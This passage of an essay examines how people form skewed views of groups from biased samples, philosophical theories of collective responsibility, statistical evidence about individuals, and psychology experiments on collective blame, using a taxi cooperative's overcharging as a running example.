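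In a second experiment with 2,005 people, some participants only watched another person's choices and their results. They judged the groups at least as unequal as those who chose did, so the false impression came from the uneven sample and not from a feeling of being in control. Bai and colleagues also simulated a player using an efficient strategy for such games, which chose each group in proportion to how likely it seemed to be the best. The simulated player formed the same kind of false impressions. When the groups really differed, with help rates from 10 to 90 per cent, both the simulated player and the participants mostly found the best group and judged the groups more accurately.

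These participants had no history with the four groups and at most 40 cents at stake, so the experiments can't show how much prejudice begins this way. They do show that prejudice can begin without hostility or faulty reasoning. In the retail records, by contrast, a good first experience made little difference, so most of the harm there came from avoiding a group rather than settling on another.

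### Finding the error

The clearest warning sign of a skewed view is that the number of encounters depended on how they went. A visitor who stopped taking taxis after a bad ride, or a manager who stopped hiring from a group after one hire left early, has a sample that was bound to end with a failure. It is reasonable to treat the resulting estimate as probably too low and to look for more cases.

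It also helps to compare people who could choose whom they dealt with and people who couldn't. If guests whose hotel books their taxis think better of the drivers than guests who pick their own, avoidance may explain the lower opinion. But the hotel may use better drivers, so the comparison works best when the hotel books whichever car is next in line.

Physicians can test themselves with a comparison based on Sarsons's design. After a patient dies under a female surgeon, they can look up the last comparable death under a male surgeon and check how they responded. If they sent him the next patient as usual and blamed the patient's condition for the death, they need a reason why that explanation does not fit this time. A hospital can make the same comparison with its referral records, without asking anyone what they believe.

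After a bad experience with someone from a group, a manager may set the bar too high for hiring others from it. One possible sign is that the few people the manager still hires from the group do clearly better than the rest of the staff. This is only a hint, because judging the bar requires knowing how well the people who only just qualified do, and the average for everyone hired from the group is a poor guide to that.

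### Correcting it

The simplest correction is to fix the number of trials in advance. In the two-group example, an employer who makes a set number of hires from the unfamiliar group before judging it, and then follows the old rule, wrongly gives up on the group much less often.

| Hires before the employer may give up | Employers who eventually give up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 11% |

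Trying ten workers from the less familiar group risks only a small loss. If the group's true success rate is 30 per cent, the employer gets two fewer successes, on average, than from ten hires from the familiar group, who succeed half the time. If the true rate is 70 per cent, an employer who gives up on the group loses an average of two successes in every ten later hires.

Small employers may not hire often enough to recover the cost of trying workers from an unfamiliar group, and what one employer learns mostly benefits others. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) model the result in a market of short-sighted firms, which rarely hire from the minority and so go on underestimating it. Even a slight imbalance in the groups' numbers often leads to this. Komiyama and Noda propose either a subsidy for hiring from the less familiar group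 or the Rooney Rule, which comes from American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their model the measure can be temporary, because firms no longer need it once they have the data.

*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies similar reasoning to software that selects job applicants. Ordinary software picks the candidates with the highest predicted quality, so it never learns about the kinds of people it doesn't pick. The paper's alternative ranks candidates by the most optimistic prediction consistent with the data. This favours groups with little data, even though the program isn't designed to aim for diversity. The firm may hire some weaker workers while it is learning.

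Another remedy is to learn from other people's cases as well as one's own. Benson and Lepage suggest hiring tools that draw on the experience of many managers, which would have shown a new manager that black and white hires leave at almost the same rate. Shared information could also help physicians. McCarthy and Richards-Shubik (2026), in *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, studied 4.5 million joint replacements and found that physicians adjust their referrals based on how their own patients fared. They estimate that if physicians had full information about specialists' quality, about a quarter of patients would go to a different specialist, and patients' results would improve by a small but meaningful amount.

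Accurate information doesn't always change someone's view of a group. In an online labour market described in *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022), employers received accurate figures on the productivity of black and white workers. How much they used the figures depended on their implicit biases, the associations that psychologists measure without asking people for their opinions. An employer who merely lacked information will correct their estimate, but one who was attached to it may not.

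Seeing more cases oneself can help. In Sarsons's data, the gap between male and female surgeons after a death disappeared once the surgeon had done about 22 successful operations for the physician in the previous year. The visitor, who has far less at stake, can easily get more cases by asking a few drivers on different days what they would charge for the trip to the station and counting how many name the proper fare.

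## Deciding whether the group is responsible

A person or group can be responsible for the €30 fare only if they have some connection with it. So even if the visitor establishes that 35 of the 40 drivers overcharge, that count alone does not make the cooperative responsible.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg set out the usual conditions for responsibility in a 1968 paper, since translated into Russian as *Коллективная ответственность* (Feinberg, 2025). A person is responsible for a harm if they caused or contributed to it, they were at fault, and the faulty part of their conduct led to the harm.

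### Causing, blame, repair and prevention

People use "responsible" in at least four senses. Someone may have *caused* a harm, *deserve blame* for it, *owe repair* for it, or have a *duty to prevent it from happening again*.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. The dispatcher who sent the car helped to cause the overcharge, and so did the visitor by getting in. Omissions can involve even more people. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines someone trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. The victim would have lived if any pair had done so, so the death depended on every pair's inaction. But we blame only those who could have helped and knowingly did not.

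Blame does not pass from one person to another. Feinberg held that liability can be transferred but guilt cannot, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt agreed in her reply to him, *Collective Responsibility* (Arendt, 1987). She wrote, "Where all are guilty, nobody is", and recalled that in post-war Germany the cry "We are all guilty" had sounded noble but had mostly helped the people who really were guilty.

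The duty to repair can pass to someone else. In Feinberg's example, an employer must often compensate the victim of a careless employee, even if the employee disobeyed orders and the employer hired, trained and supervised him properly. The employer can usually afford to pay, and the rule encourages employers to be careful about whom they send out. Kelly (2018), in *Reparative Justice*, argues that someone can be enough at fault to owe repair without being fully culpable.

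Someone who has done nothing wrong may still have a duty to prevent a repetition. If the cooperative elects a new chairwoman the day after the ride, she did not cause the overcharge and is not to blame for it, but she may be the person best placed to prevent another.

### Only persons can be guilty

The Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis thought that talk of group guilt was a mistake. In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), written while people were debating the guilt of the Germans, he argued that if guilt could be shared, other people's choices would make us worse people, which he found preposterous.

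A burglary may involve a man who plans it, a reluctant novice who helps, an acquaintance who supplies information and a dealer who sells the goods. Lewis wrote, "It is not one crime that we have but many", and held that each person's guilt is proportionate to his part. He treated larger wrongs in the same way. If a poor woman steals a loaf for her starving children, she alone is responsible for the theft, though her circumstances may excuse it. Other people are responsible for leaving her in need, each to the extent that they could have done something about it.

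A difficulty for Lewis is that large organisations can do great harm through many small failings. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An official inquiry found that the company was sloppy at every level, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. If only persons can be guilty, there seems to be much less blame to assign than one would expect.

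Lewis can reply that some blame may simply be missing. List, who disagrees with him about groups, admits that missing blame does not prove that a group is guilty. For example, there may be nobody to blame when a crowd stampedes by freak accident.

Lewis also held that people are guilty only of conduct they themselves thought wrong, which is harder to accept. If every driver believed that visitors ought to pay triple, nobody in the cooperative would be guilty, including the man who took the €30. But someone can reject this claim and still agree that only persons bear guilt.

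### Feinberg's four arrangements

Feinberg was less strict than Lewis. He distinguished four ways people come to hold a whole group responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets them out.

In some groups, members are liable for one another without being at fault. In medieval England, a group of neighbours had to produce any member who committed an offence or pay a fine. Feinberg thought this defensible because there were no police, the neighbours were close-knit and could watch one another, and everyone knew the rule in advance. He thought modern societies almost never meet these conditions. A cooperative whose members had agreed in its statutes to refund any proven overcharge would come closer than most groups.

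Sometimes everyone in a group has the same fault but only one of them causes harm. For example, many people drive home after drinking at a party, and one of them hits a pedestrian. The others may be no better morally, but they are not guilty of the injury. Feinberg opposed punishing the others, partly because nobody can show what each of them would have done in the unlucky driver's place.

In other cases every member contributes. Feinberg describes two bank robbers and their helpers. One friend approves the plan, another lends a gun, a third drives the car and an uncle shelters the robbers. One neighbour takes a bribe to keep quiet, and another disapproves but does nothing. All of these people are guilty of something, though the neighbours' offences are less serious than the robbery.

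Finally, a group may be at fault even if none of its members is. In Feinberg's example, one armed man robs a carriage full of train passengers. Together they could have overpowered him, but one or two might have been shot, and nobody has a duty to be a hero. Feinberg thought the passengers had still failed as a group, because they were badly organised.

Feinberg accepted the objection that any penalty on the passengers would fall on blameless people, and held that such a group should normally not be liable. He made an exception for institutions that outlast their members. For example, a philosophy department might admit a student because two professors promise to supervise him. A year later one has left, the other has died, and no one else is willing. The department should still keep its promise, even though none of the remaining professors made it.

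### Organisations that make decisions

A department can make a promise because it has a way of making decisions. The philosopher Peter French distinguished *aggregates*, such as a mob or all the veterans of a war, from *conglomerates*, such as a company or a university, which have decision procedures and remain the same body when their members change. He argued that a conglomerate can itself be morally responsible.

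List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed a similar view in *Group Agency* (2011). On List's account, anything that can be held responsible must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on that judgement, have access to the information it needs, and have control over what it does. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions, unlike a crowd of pedestrians.

List argues that although a company acts only through people, its responsibility need not be the sum of theirs, and gives the example of a three-judge court that reaches a verdict none of its judges supports. The same thing could happen at the cooperative. Suppose three directors must decide whether to charge visitors a supplement, and the statutes allow it only if it is necessary, legal and fair. The directors vote on each of these points, and the statutes determine the decision from those votes.

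| | Necessary? | Legal? | Fair? | Charge the supplement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the statutes |

All three directors oppose the supplement, but the cooperative will charge it. Nobody voted for the result, so we can't assign blame by looking at who voted for it. List adds that individuals are responsible for the parts they play, for instance as managers, directors or founders, but that their shares need not add up to the organisation's responsibility.

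The example is less of a problem for Lewis than it looks, because the directors can see the outcome. If they let the supplement stand, each of them is to blame for that. It is more plausible that only the organisation is responsible when nobody sees the whole situation, as in the ferry company.

The account does not cover every group that people blame. The 40 drivers have an office and statutes, which "the people here" lack. Radenovic (2024) points out that ethnic, cultural and national groups have no clear decision procedure, though they are not random gatherings either. A nation cannot make decisions, although the state named after it can.

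### Strangers who could have acted

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether even a random collection of people can be morally responsible. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) describes a case modelled on hers, in which a man beats up a defenceless passenger on an underground train. No witness could stop him alone, but two could together, and none of them acts. Held argued that the witnesses are responsible for failing to act as a group, and that each therefore shares the responsibility, perhaps in very different proportions.

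Schmid asks us to imagine a witness who does everything she can, calling the police and asking the other witnesses for help, while they look away. She belongs to the collection that failed but has done nothing wrong, so it seems false that each member shares the responsibility. Schmid's answer is that the witnesses, including her, failed together, but the blame falls on those who refused to help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the simpler view that such cases raise questions only about individuals.

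Held also makes the weaker claim that each person is sometimes responsible for not trying to turn the strangers into an organised group, even if nobody is responsible for not doing what only a group could do. This claim avoids the objection because each witness could have made that attempt alone.

The witnesses also knew what was happening and could speak to one another. Neither may be true of people who merely share a nationality, a sex or a profession. Petersson argues that such categories carry no moral weight by themselves, and that something must link the individual to what the group did, such as a shared attitude that explains the harm.

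### Benefiting and taking part

Some philosophers hold that people who gain from a wrong should help to repair it, even if they are innocent. In 1975 Robert Fullinwider objected with the example of workmen, hired by a neighbour, who pave the wrong driveway while its owner is on holiday. The owner has gained at the neighbour's expense, but it isn't obvious that he must pay for something he never asked for. One reply is that a person can return money, unlike paving, without ending up worse off than before. Someone who keeps the money after learning where it came from has also made a choice.

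In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young discusses harms that nobody intends. She describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness because she can't find an affordable flat within reach of her work. The landlords, agents and employers involved have all followed the normal rules. Young thought that blame is mostly out of place here, but that everyone whose actions help to keep such a system going shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. The size of their share depends on their power, how much they gain from the system, their interest in changing it and how well they can act together.

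In a foreword to the same book, Martha Nussbaum objected that when people neglect a duty for long enough, their neglect becomes a past failing, and asked why we should not blame them for it. Young agreed that people who do nothing deserve criticism, but did not want to call them guilty. Young's followers could accept Nussbaum's point with little change to their view, because blaming someone for not helping is different from blaming them for the injustice itself.

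### Questions for the cooperative

These positions suggest what the visitor should ask about the cooperative:

- Did anyone besides the driver help to bring about this fare, by doing something or by failing to?
- What did they know, and what could they have done about it at a reasonable cost?
- Can the group make decisions, and did it make one about this?
- Who sold the ride, who promised what, and where did the money go?
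- Who can stop it from happening again?

The answers differ from one version of the story to another.

| What happened | Who is to blame | Who owes the €20 | Who must prevent a repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office ordered the overcharging | Those who gave the order, and the driver | The cooperative and the driver | The cooperative |
| The office ignored complaints | The driver for the fare, the office for its neglect | The driver and the cooperative | The office |
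| Members unknowingly shared the profit | The driver | The driver, and the members for what reached them | Whoever runs the common fund |
| Other drivers could have stopped it | The driver, and those who knew and could easily have acted | The driver | The drivers together |
| Nobody else knew | The driver | The driver, and the cooperative if it guaranteed the fare | The office, once it has a complaint |

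If the office gave the order, Lewis would blame the directors who voted for it, while List could blame the cooperative as well. If those directors have since retired, the cooperative is still to blame on List's view, but on Lewis's it can at most be made to pay. The driver is less to blame if he would have lost his job by refusing, but he still bears some blame because he took the money.

If the office ignored eleven complaints, it is to blame for ignoring them. Lewis likewise says that a minister who condones a colleague's wrongdoing answers for his own act. The other drivers may resemble the robbers' friends. One who taught the driver the trick is an accomplice, while one who heard about it and did nothing has done something much less serious. McGary goes further in *Morality and Collective Liability* (1986), arguing that members can be liable for a harmful practice if they don't dissociate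 themselves from it.

If members share the profit, the sums are usually small. Suppose a tenth of every fare goes into a common fund. The extra €20 then adds €2 to the fund, or five cents for each of the 40 members. The members should give back the €2 when they learn of it, but their gain isn't a reason for them to owe the other €18.

If the other drivers could have stopped him, their blame depends on how. Perhaps they could have refused to let him queue at the station, but that would have worked only if most of them took part. In that case, each driver who knew and didn't suggest it is to blame, but one who suggested it and was turned down is not.

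Even if nobody in the office knew beforehand, the office knows once the visitor has complained. If it then does nothing, it is in the same position as the office that ignored eleven complaints.

### One spectator out of a thousand

A high count may be evidence about what the office knew, but it can't make a particular driver guilty of anything. The best-known illustration is in Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case they normally have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, and the chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1 per cent.

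Cohen thought it plainly unjust that the spectator should lose. If the organisers could win against him, they could win against every spectator, and so collect 1,000 admissions on top of the 499 they already had. At €10 a seat, they would take €14,990 for seats worth €10,000. He concluded that courts do not use "more likely than not" to mean a mathematical probability.

Someone who defends relying on the numbers can answer that courts make mistakes either way. If the organisers sued everyone, finding them all liable would be wrong 499 times, and finding none liable would be wrong 501 times. Most philosophers have nevertheless sided with Cohen's intuition and tried to say what such evidence lacks.

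In 1986 Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence against someone should be causally connected with what that person did. A witness who says she saw the spectator on the fence says so because he was there, but the number of unpaid seats has no such connection with him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher added in 2012 that people who would lose in court whether or not they had paid have no reason to pay. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid. If this spectator had paid, the number would be about the same and the organisers would still sue him.

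Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, thinks the puzzle rests on a mistake about how courts work. Courts start from a particular act and ask whether the defendant did it. There were 501 separate illegal entries, and without other evidence the chance that this spectator made any given one of them is one in 1,000. This reasoning seems right if he is charged with climbing the fence at a certain moment, but it is less convincing if the organisers claim the price of his seat, because the act in question is then his own failure to pay. Schauer accepts that his answer doesn't cover every case. If a bus causes an accident and one company runs most of the buses on that route, the act is specific enough, but most people still feel that the company's share of the buses should not be enough to make it liable.

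The visitor can't take a driver to court just because 35 out of 40 drivers overcharge. Even if he is one of the 35, that doesn't show that he was the driver on the €30 ride.

Numbers about the driver himself are different from numbers about his group. Schauer imagines a man whom four women independently accuse of sexual assault, where each accusation is 80 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all four are false is 0.2⁴, so it is 99.84 per cent likely that he committed at least one assault, even if no single accusation can be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Schauer asks whether courts should be able to convict in such a case. Whatever the answer, the evidence is about what this man did, and it doesn't put innocent people under suspicion merely for belonging to a group.

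### Believing a statistic about a person

A court can decline to use a group statistic, but the visitor still has to form some belief about the next driver. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be wrong to apply an accurate statistic to an individual.

In a 2011 paper on implicit bias, Tamar Szabó Gendler discussed what happened to the Black historian John Hope Franklin at his Washington club in 1995. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black people she had seen there probably were staff. Gendler argued that in a society divided by race, people's thinking suffers whether or not they take in accurate information about groups. If they ignore it, some of their estimates get worse. If they take it in, they either make mistakes like this woman's or use mental effort to suppress the associations.

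Ignoring the statistic may do less harm than it seems. Franklin pointed out to the woman that all the club's attendants wore uniforms. He was not wearing one, so the relevant figure was the share of attendants among people without uniforms, which was zero. In 2017 Katherine Puddifoot argued more generally that even a stereotype that reflects an accurate statistic can make people's judgements worse, because it affects what they notice and remember about an individual.

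Rima Basu holds that the problem is also moral. Suppose a waiter has good evidence that Black diners tip less on average, and concludes that the Black man at his table will tip badly. Basu thinks this belief wrongs the diner even if it is true and the waiter serves him perfectly, because it treats him as something to predict and not as a person who will make up his own mind. She and others have defended *moral encroachment*, the view that the moral risks of a belief can raise the amount of evidence needed to justify it.

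Critics reply that evidence alone should settle what to believe. In 1985 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defended *evidentialism*, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence. Georgi Gardiner applied this view to the dispute in 2018. She argued that if the waiter's belief seems unreasonable, the usual explanation is that the evidence does not support it. If the evidence does support it, she argued, the fault must lie elsewhere, for example in how he treats the diner or in why he was thinking about race at all. Evidentialists can add that a moral objection to a belief, like a wish that it were false, is not evidence against it.

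It matters which of three things the waiter believes. "Diners like him tip less on average" is a statement about a group. "He will probably tip less than average" is a prediction that more evidence about the man could overturn. It doesn't always follow from the group average, since a few very low tips can pull an average down. "He is a bad tipper" is a verdict on him, which an average can't justify. Many defenders of moral encroachment object mainly to the verdict, and a careful evidentialist would reject it too. The two sides still disagree about the prediction, and Basu's argument against treating people as things to predict would also apply to it.

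The visitor can avoid much of the difficulty by asking for the price before getting in, which is reasonable with 35 of 40 drivers overcharging. If the visitor asks every driver, including those in towns with a good reputation, the visitor accuses nobody by asking, and each answer is evidence about the driver who gave it.

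## What leads people to blame the whole group

Some overcharged visitors blame the cooperative at once, and others think only of blaming the driver. Few would ask who knew, who profited and who promised what before blaming the cooperative. Psychologists call it *collective blame* when people blame a group, or members who took no part, for what some members did. Their experiments suggest that how readily people do this depends a good deal on whether they see the group as a single unit.

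### Families, teams and people in a queue

In 1958 the psychologist Donald Campbell coined the word *entitativity* for the degree to which people see a collection of individuals as one unit. He took his criteria for entitativity from research on how people see objects. We see a flock of birds as one thing, for instance, because the birds look alike, keep close together and turn at the same moment.

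Psychologists usually measure entitativity by asking people to rate it. In 2000, Brian Lickel and colleagues asked people in the United States and Poland to rate 40 groups on how much each was really a group, and on eight other properties. The amount of interaction among members best predicted how much people saw them as a group. People also gave higher group ratings when the group mattered to its members, or when members shared goals, shared outcomes or resembled one another. They gave slightly lower ratings to large groups and to groups that were easy to join and leave.

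This kind of rating can mix the impression of unity, called entitativity, with its causes. According to *Joining the gender war online*, a paper on online disputes between men and women, researchers have since developed a questionnaire that measures entitativity separately from causes such as similarity and effects such as stereotyping. It works for both online and face-to-face groups.

Entitativity is also different from ρ. Drivers who eat lunch together every day look like a unit, but each may still set his own fares, in which case ρ for overcharging would be low. Drivers in ten towns who rent meters from the same careless firm have never met, but one of their meters is strong evidence about the others.

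Sherman and Percy (2010), in *The Psychology of Collective Responsibility*, explain why an impression of unity might lead to blame. People expect an individual to have a stable character, so someone who sees a stranger help an old man across the street concludes that the stranger is kind. They don't usually expect this of groups. We can believe that Jake, a football player, is slow to warm up in relationships and then becomes clingy, but it would be very odd to say this of his team. The more a group looks like a unit, the more people judge it as they judge a person and treat its members as interchangeable. They then attribute a fare that one driver charged to "the drivers".

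Sherman and Percy conclude that it makes psychological sense to hold a tightly knit company responsible for its members' wrongdoing. This explains why juries and customers do so, but it doesn't show that they are right, because a company can look like a unit without having played any part in the act.

### Who else people blamed for Columbine

In April 1999 two students at Columbine High School in Colorado shot dead 12 other students and a teacher, and then killed themselves. Americans argued about who else was to blame. In 2003 Lickel, Toni Schmader and David Hamilton reported that people assigned more responsibility to groups connected with the killers, such as their parents and their circle of friends, the more those groups seemed to be a unit.

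Two beliefs helped to explain the link. People tended to think that a close group had encouraged the killers or made the attack easier, which the psychologists called responsibility by *commission*, and that it had failed to stop them, which they called responsibility by *omission*. In 2006 Thomas Denson, Lickel and colleagues found that the same two beliefs played a part when people judged wrongdoing by members of many kinds of group. A later Czech survey largely confirmed their results.

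If the other members had helped or had neglected to prevent the harm, that would be a good reason to blame them, since philosophers also ask who contributed to a harm and who could have prevented it. But people often infer the help or neglect from how close the group is, without having seen either. Some signs of closeness are better evidence of help or neglect than others.

| Why the group looks like a unit | What this can show about responsibility |
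|---|---|
| The members see each other often | They may have known, and had chances to object |
| They share their takings | They may have gained, or had a reason to keep quiet |
| They work for the same goal | They may have had a reason to help, if the act served it |
| They look, speak or dress alike | Nothing by itself |

The reason to ask the other drivers what they knew would be that they all eat lunch together every day, rather than that they have the same accent. Even daily contact only justifies asking, because colleagues who see each other every day may never discuss fares.

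Members of a group seem to make a similar distinction when they feel bad about each other's conduct. In *Vicarious Shame and Guilt*, Lickel, Schmader and colleagues (2005) asked people to recall feeling ashamed or guilty about something another person had done. People felt guilt mostly when they had a lot to do with the wrongdoer and thought they had some control over the event, and it made them want to repair the damage. They felt shame mostly when the act reflected on an identity they shared with the wrongdoer, and it made them want to keep their distance. A taxi driver may well be ashamed of a colleague in another town whom he has never met, but that doesn't show he shares the blame.

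### The group's mind and its members' minds

In 2012 the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young asked how far people think a group has a mind of its own, meaning that it can make plans, have intentions and think for itself. In one experiment, 62 people read about 12 student clubs. In one version, the members of the drama club came from the same town, lived in the same house and had recently acted in the same production. In another, they came from all over the world, lived all over the city and had acted in different productions. Participants rated each club and its average member from 1 to 7.

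| | Tightly knit clubs | Loose clubs |
|---|---|---|
| The club has a mind | 4.48 | 3.15 |
| The average member has a mind | 5.43 | 6.05 |
| The club is responsible for what it does | 5.16 | 3.89 |
| The average member is responsible for what the club does | 4.49 | 3.38 |
| The average member is responsible for their own acts | 5.87 | 6.04 |

When people attributed more of a mind to a club, they attributed less of one to its members. Yet they held the members of a tightly knit club more responsible for what the club did. This is strange, since we normally excuse people who can't think for themselves. Holding them responsible may still be reasonable, because members of a close club are more likely to have helped make its decisions.

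Waytz and Young first found the trade-off in two surveys, with 24 and 18 participants. Across 20 groups, the correlation between how much mind people attributed to a group and how much they attributed to its members was −0.60 in one survey and −0.71 in the other. These correlations are between average ratings, and can be far larger than correlations between individual answers, as Robinson's census figures showed for states and regions. The experiment with the clubs is better evidence, and it found a difference of about 0.6 points out of 7 in the mind attributed to members. But it concerned what a club does together, and a driver who invents a fare on his own isn't carrying out the cooperative's plan, unless people already see him as part of a group that makes plans.

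Seeing a group as one mind can also make its individual members seem less guilty. In a final experiment, 25 people watched animated fish that swam either in formation or independently. They held the fish in formation more responsible as a group and less responsible as individuals. Effron, Kakkar and Knowles (2018) similarly reported that belonging to a cohesive group benefits people who express prejudice but harms the group.

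People also judge individuals less harshly when they do harm together. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022), 1,002 Americans read stories about people who did harm alone or with others. In one story, Stacey realises that a climbing harness is faulty, straps Kate into it and lets her go first, and Kate falls to her death. In another version, Stacey does this with two friends. Participants thought Stacey deserved less punishment when she acted with others, whether the death was intended or accidental. When the attempt to kill failed, acting with others made no difference.

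Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people see each member of a group as having caused less of the harm, but not as having intended the killing any less. They therefore expected no discount for acts that disgust people but have no victim. An experiment in which 479 people judged only such acts found none. The other experiment, which compared the two kinds of act, was less clear. It found a discount for acting together of about three points out of 100 for both kinds, and a difference appeared only in an unplanned analysis of each person's first few answers. Unexpectedly, people who had neither meant nor done any harm got slightly more punishment if they had been in a group.

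Many legal systems, including those of many American states, do not divide responsibility for a joint killing in this way. Lewis would not either, since he held that each burglar is guilty of his own part. If Stacey and two friends could each have warned Kate, the presence of the other two does not excuse Stacey. So people can blame uninvolved members too much and, at the same time, blame those who took part too little. For example, a visitor who is furious with "the drivers here" may be less angry than he should be with the man who took the €20.

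In three experiments, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, found that people assign more responsibility for a joint outcome to members who can influence the rest, and still more if those members know they can. By this standard, an experienced driver whom younger drivers copy bears more responsibility than a beginner, which is consistent with judging each person by what they could have done.

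### A grandson in New York and in Seoul

People sometimes hold a person responsible for a wrong that took place before he was born. Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in 2022 with 649 Americans and 641 South Koreans. Participants read about Sam, a factory owner who exploits a poor family, whose two youngest members die while working for him. Decades later Brian, a lawyer, wins the lottery and wants to give $10,000 to charity. Participants divided the money between the family's descendants, who are still poor, and a fund for hungry children. The Korean version was set in Seoul instead of New York and used Korean names.

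| Brian's relation to Sam | Average amount for the family's descendants |
|---|---|
| Grandson by blood | $6,875 |
| Grandson by adoption | $6,412 |
| Grandson through his grandmother's second marriage | $6,069 |
| None | $5,859 |

Participants gave the descendants about $1,000 more when Brian was related to Sam by blood. They gave the descendants more than half the money even when Brian had nothing to do with Sam, so most of it probably reflected sympathy for the family. When Brian had gone to college on Sam's money, participants gave about $630 more than when he had not, and held him clearly more responsible. Philosophers take benefiting from a wrong more seriously than blood as a ground for responsibility, though they disagree about whether an innocent beneficiary owes anything.

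Koreans gave the descendants $6,996 on average and Americans $5,647. On a scale from 1 to 5, Koreans rated Brian's responsibility at 2.90 and Americans at 2.03. The psychologists had also expected Koreans to pay more attention to the family tie, but they didn't. Koreans gave more than Americans whatever the relation, even when there was none, so a stronger sense of family can't be the whole explanation. How closely people identified with their own families did not explain the gap either.

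The comparison has weaknesses. Only 285 of the Americans answered the question about responsibility, more than a third of those recruited were excluded for failing a simple question about the story, and there was only one story, about a family. But other evidence points the same way. In 1999 Tanya Menon, Michael Morris and colleagues compared newspaper reports on traders who had run up huge secret losses, and found that American papers wrote more about the trader and Japanese papers more about the organisation.

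Americans do not look only at individuals when they assign blame. In *Blaming for Columbine*, Strauss studied interviews, editorials and online message boards about the shootings. The idea that people are free agents who answer for their own choices was very important, but it was one of several ideas that Americans used to explain the killings.

### When the verdict comes first

The explanation so far has been that people blame a group because they see it as a unit. The ratings of the groups around the Columbine killers fit the reverse explanation equally well, since someone who already wants to blame a group has a motive to see it as a unit.

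In *They're All the Same, Sometimes*, Adelman, Yogeeswaran and Lickel (2019) varied whether a Muslim in a news story had done something good or bad. People who liked Muslims saw them as more of a unit after the good act and less of one after the bad act. As a result, they gave Muslims in general credit for the good act but no blame for the bad one. People who disliked Muslims showed the reverse pattern, but more weakly. The researchers then registered their predictions, repeated the study and got the same results.

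The more plausible explanation for a pattern like this is that people shift their view of the group to suit the verdict they prefer, as Adelman and colleagues argue. Friendly participants did this more than prejudiced ones. Ordinary learning could also produce the pattern. Someone who thinks well of Muslims and hears that one of them has done wrong learns that Muslims differ more than expected, and so has a reason to see them as less uniform. A good act gives no such reason, because it fits what that person already thought. But there are about two billion Muslims, and everybody has heard of good and bad ones, so one more story should make almost no difference.

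Waytz and Young's experiment shows that unity can also come first, because the psychologists chose which clubs to describe as close and participants had no reason to like one club better than another. Both probably happen and strengthen each other.

An accuser can check for the backward kind by imagining that the same person had done something good. A visitor who would thank only the taxi driver for returning a forgotten wallet, but blames all 40 drivers in the cooperative for the fare, needs to name a difference between the cases. One possible difference is that colleagues who knew about the overcharging and kept quiet did something wrong, whereas colleagues who knew he was honest did nothing to deserve thanks. But the difference can't be that the drivers form a unit, because they are just as much of a unit in both cases.

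How people describe the groups also affects who gets blamed. *Where the Blame Lies* reports five experiments with 3,335 adults on conflicts such as the one between Israelis and Palestinians. When a description listed the subgroups that make up one side, people found more support for the view that this side was to blame. Perhaps a list brings more possible culprits to mind. Stressing a group's variety may therefore not always protect it. Brauer and Er-rafiy reduced prejudice by describing Moroccans as farmers, working women and so on, but they did not ask about blame.

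People may judge an act more harshly when the culprit belongs to a group they dislike. In Staples and Plaks's *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent* (2024), 1,451 people read about killings in which the killer's intent was more or less clear. When the intent was ambiguous, participants judged killers from a stigmatised racial or political group more harshly than others. An accuser may thus start with an exaggerated view of what one member did and then extend it to the rest of the group.

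### A contest between eight videos

In November 2015 supporters of Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris. Over the following weeks, Bruneau, Kteily and Falk asked 193 non-Muslim Americans to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible Muslims in general were for the attacks (*Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, 2018). The average rating was about 36, but the ratings varied so much that this average describes few of the participants. Those who blamed Muslims more were also more prejudiced against them (a correlation of 0.73) and more willing to sign petitions against them (0.56), though these correlations don't show which came first.

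To find out what reduces blame of the whole group, the psychologists chose eight videos made by others, each two to four minutes long, and showed each to a different group of about 175 people. A ninth group saw no video, and a tenth saw an interview with a Syrian-born woman who called Islam violent and backward. Everyone then said how responsible they thought Muslims were for the March 2016 attack on Brussels airport.

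| Video | Average blame |
|---|---|
| Islam is violent and backward | 40.1 |
| No video | 29.8 |
| Muslims in surveys like America | 23.4 |
| White Americans are kind to Muslims | 23.1 |
| People blame all Muslims for extremists, but not all Christians | 20.7 |
| Each of the other five | 28.0 to 30.9 |

Of the eight videos, only the interview about inconsistent blame made a difference that chance was unlikely to explain. Another 938 people, asked to predict the results, expected it to have no effect. With so many comparisons, one video might have done best by luck, so Bruneau and colleagues tested it again with 582 new people, alongside the hostile video and the control. The averages were almost the same as in the first test. The interview about inconsistent blame lowered blame by about ten points, and the hostile interview raised it by about as much.

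One of the losing videos followed a photographer through very different Muslim communities around the world. Blame among its viewers was 30.9, no lower than among people who saw no video. If people blame a group because it looks uniform, the video should have reduced blame. But each video mixed several arguments and styles, and Bruneau and colleagues warn against concluding from one failure that an idea doesn't work.

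### The same question about one's own group

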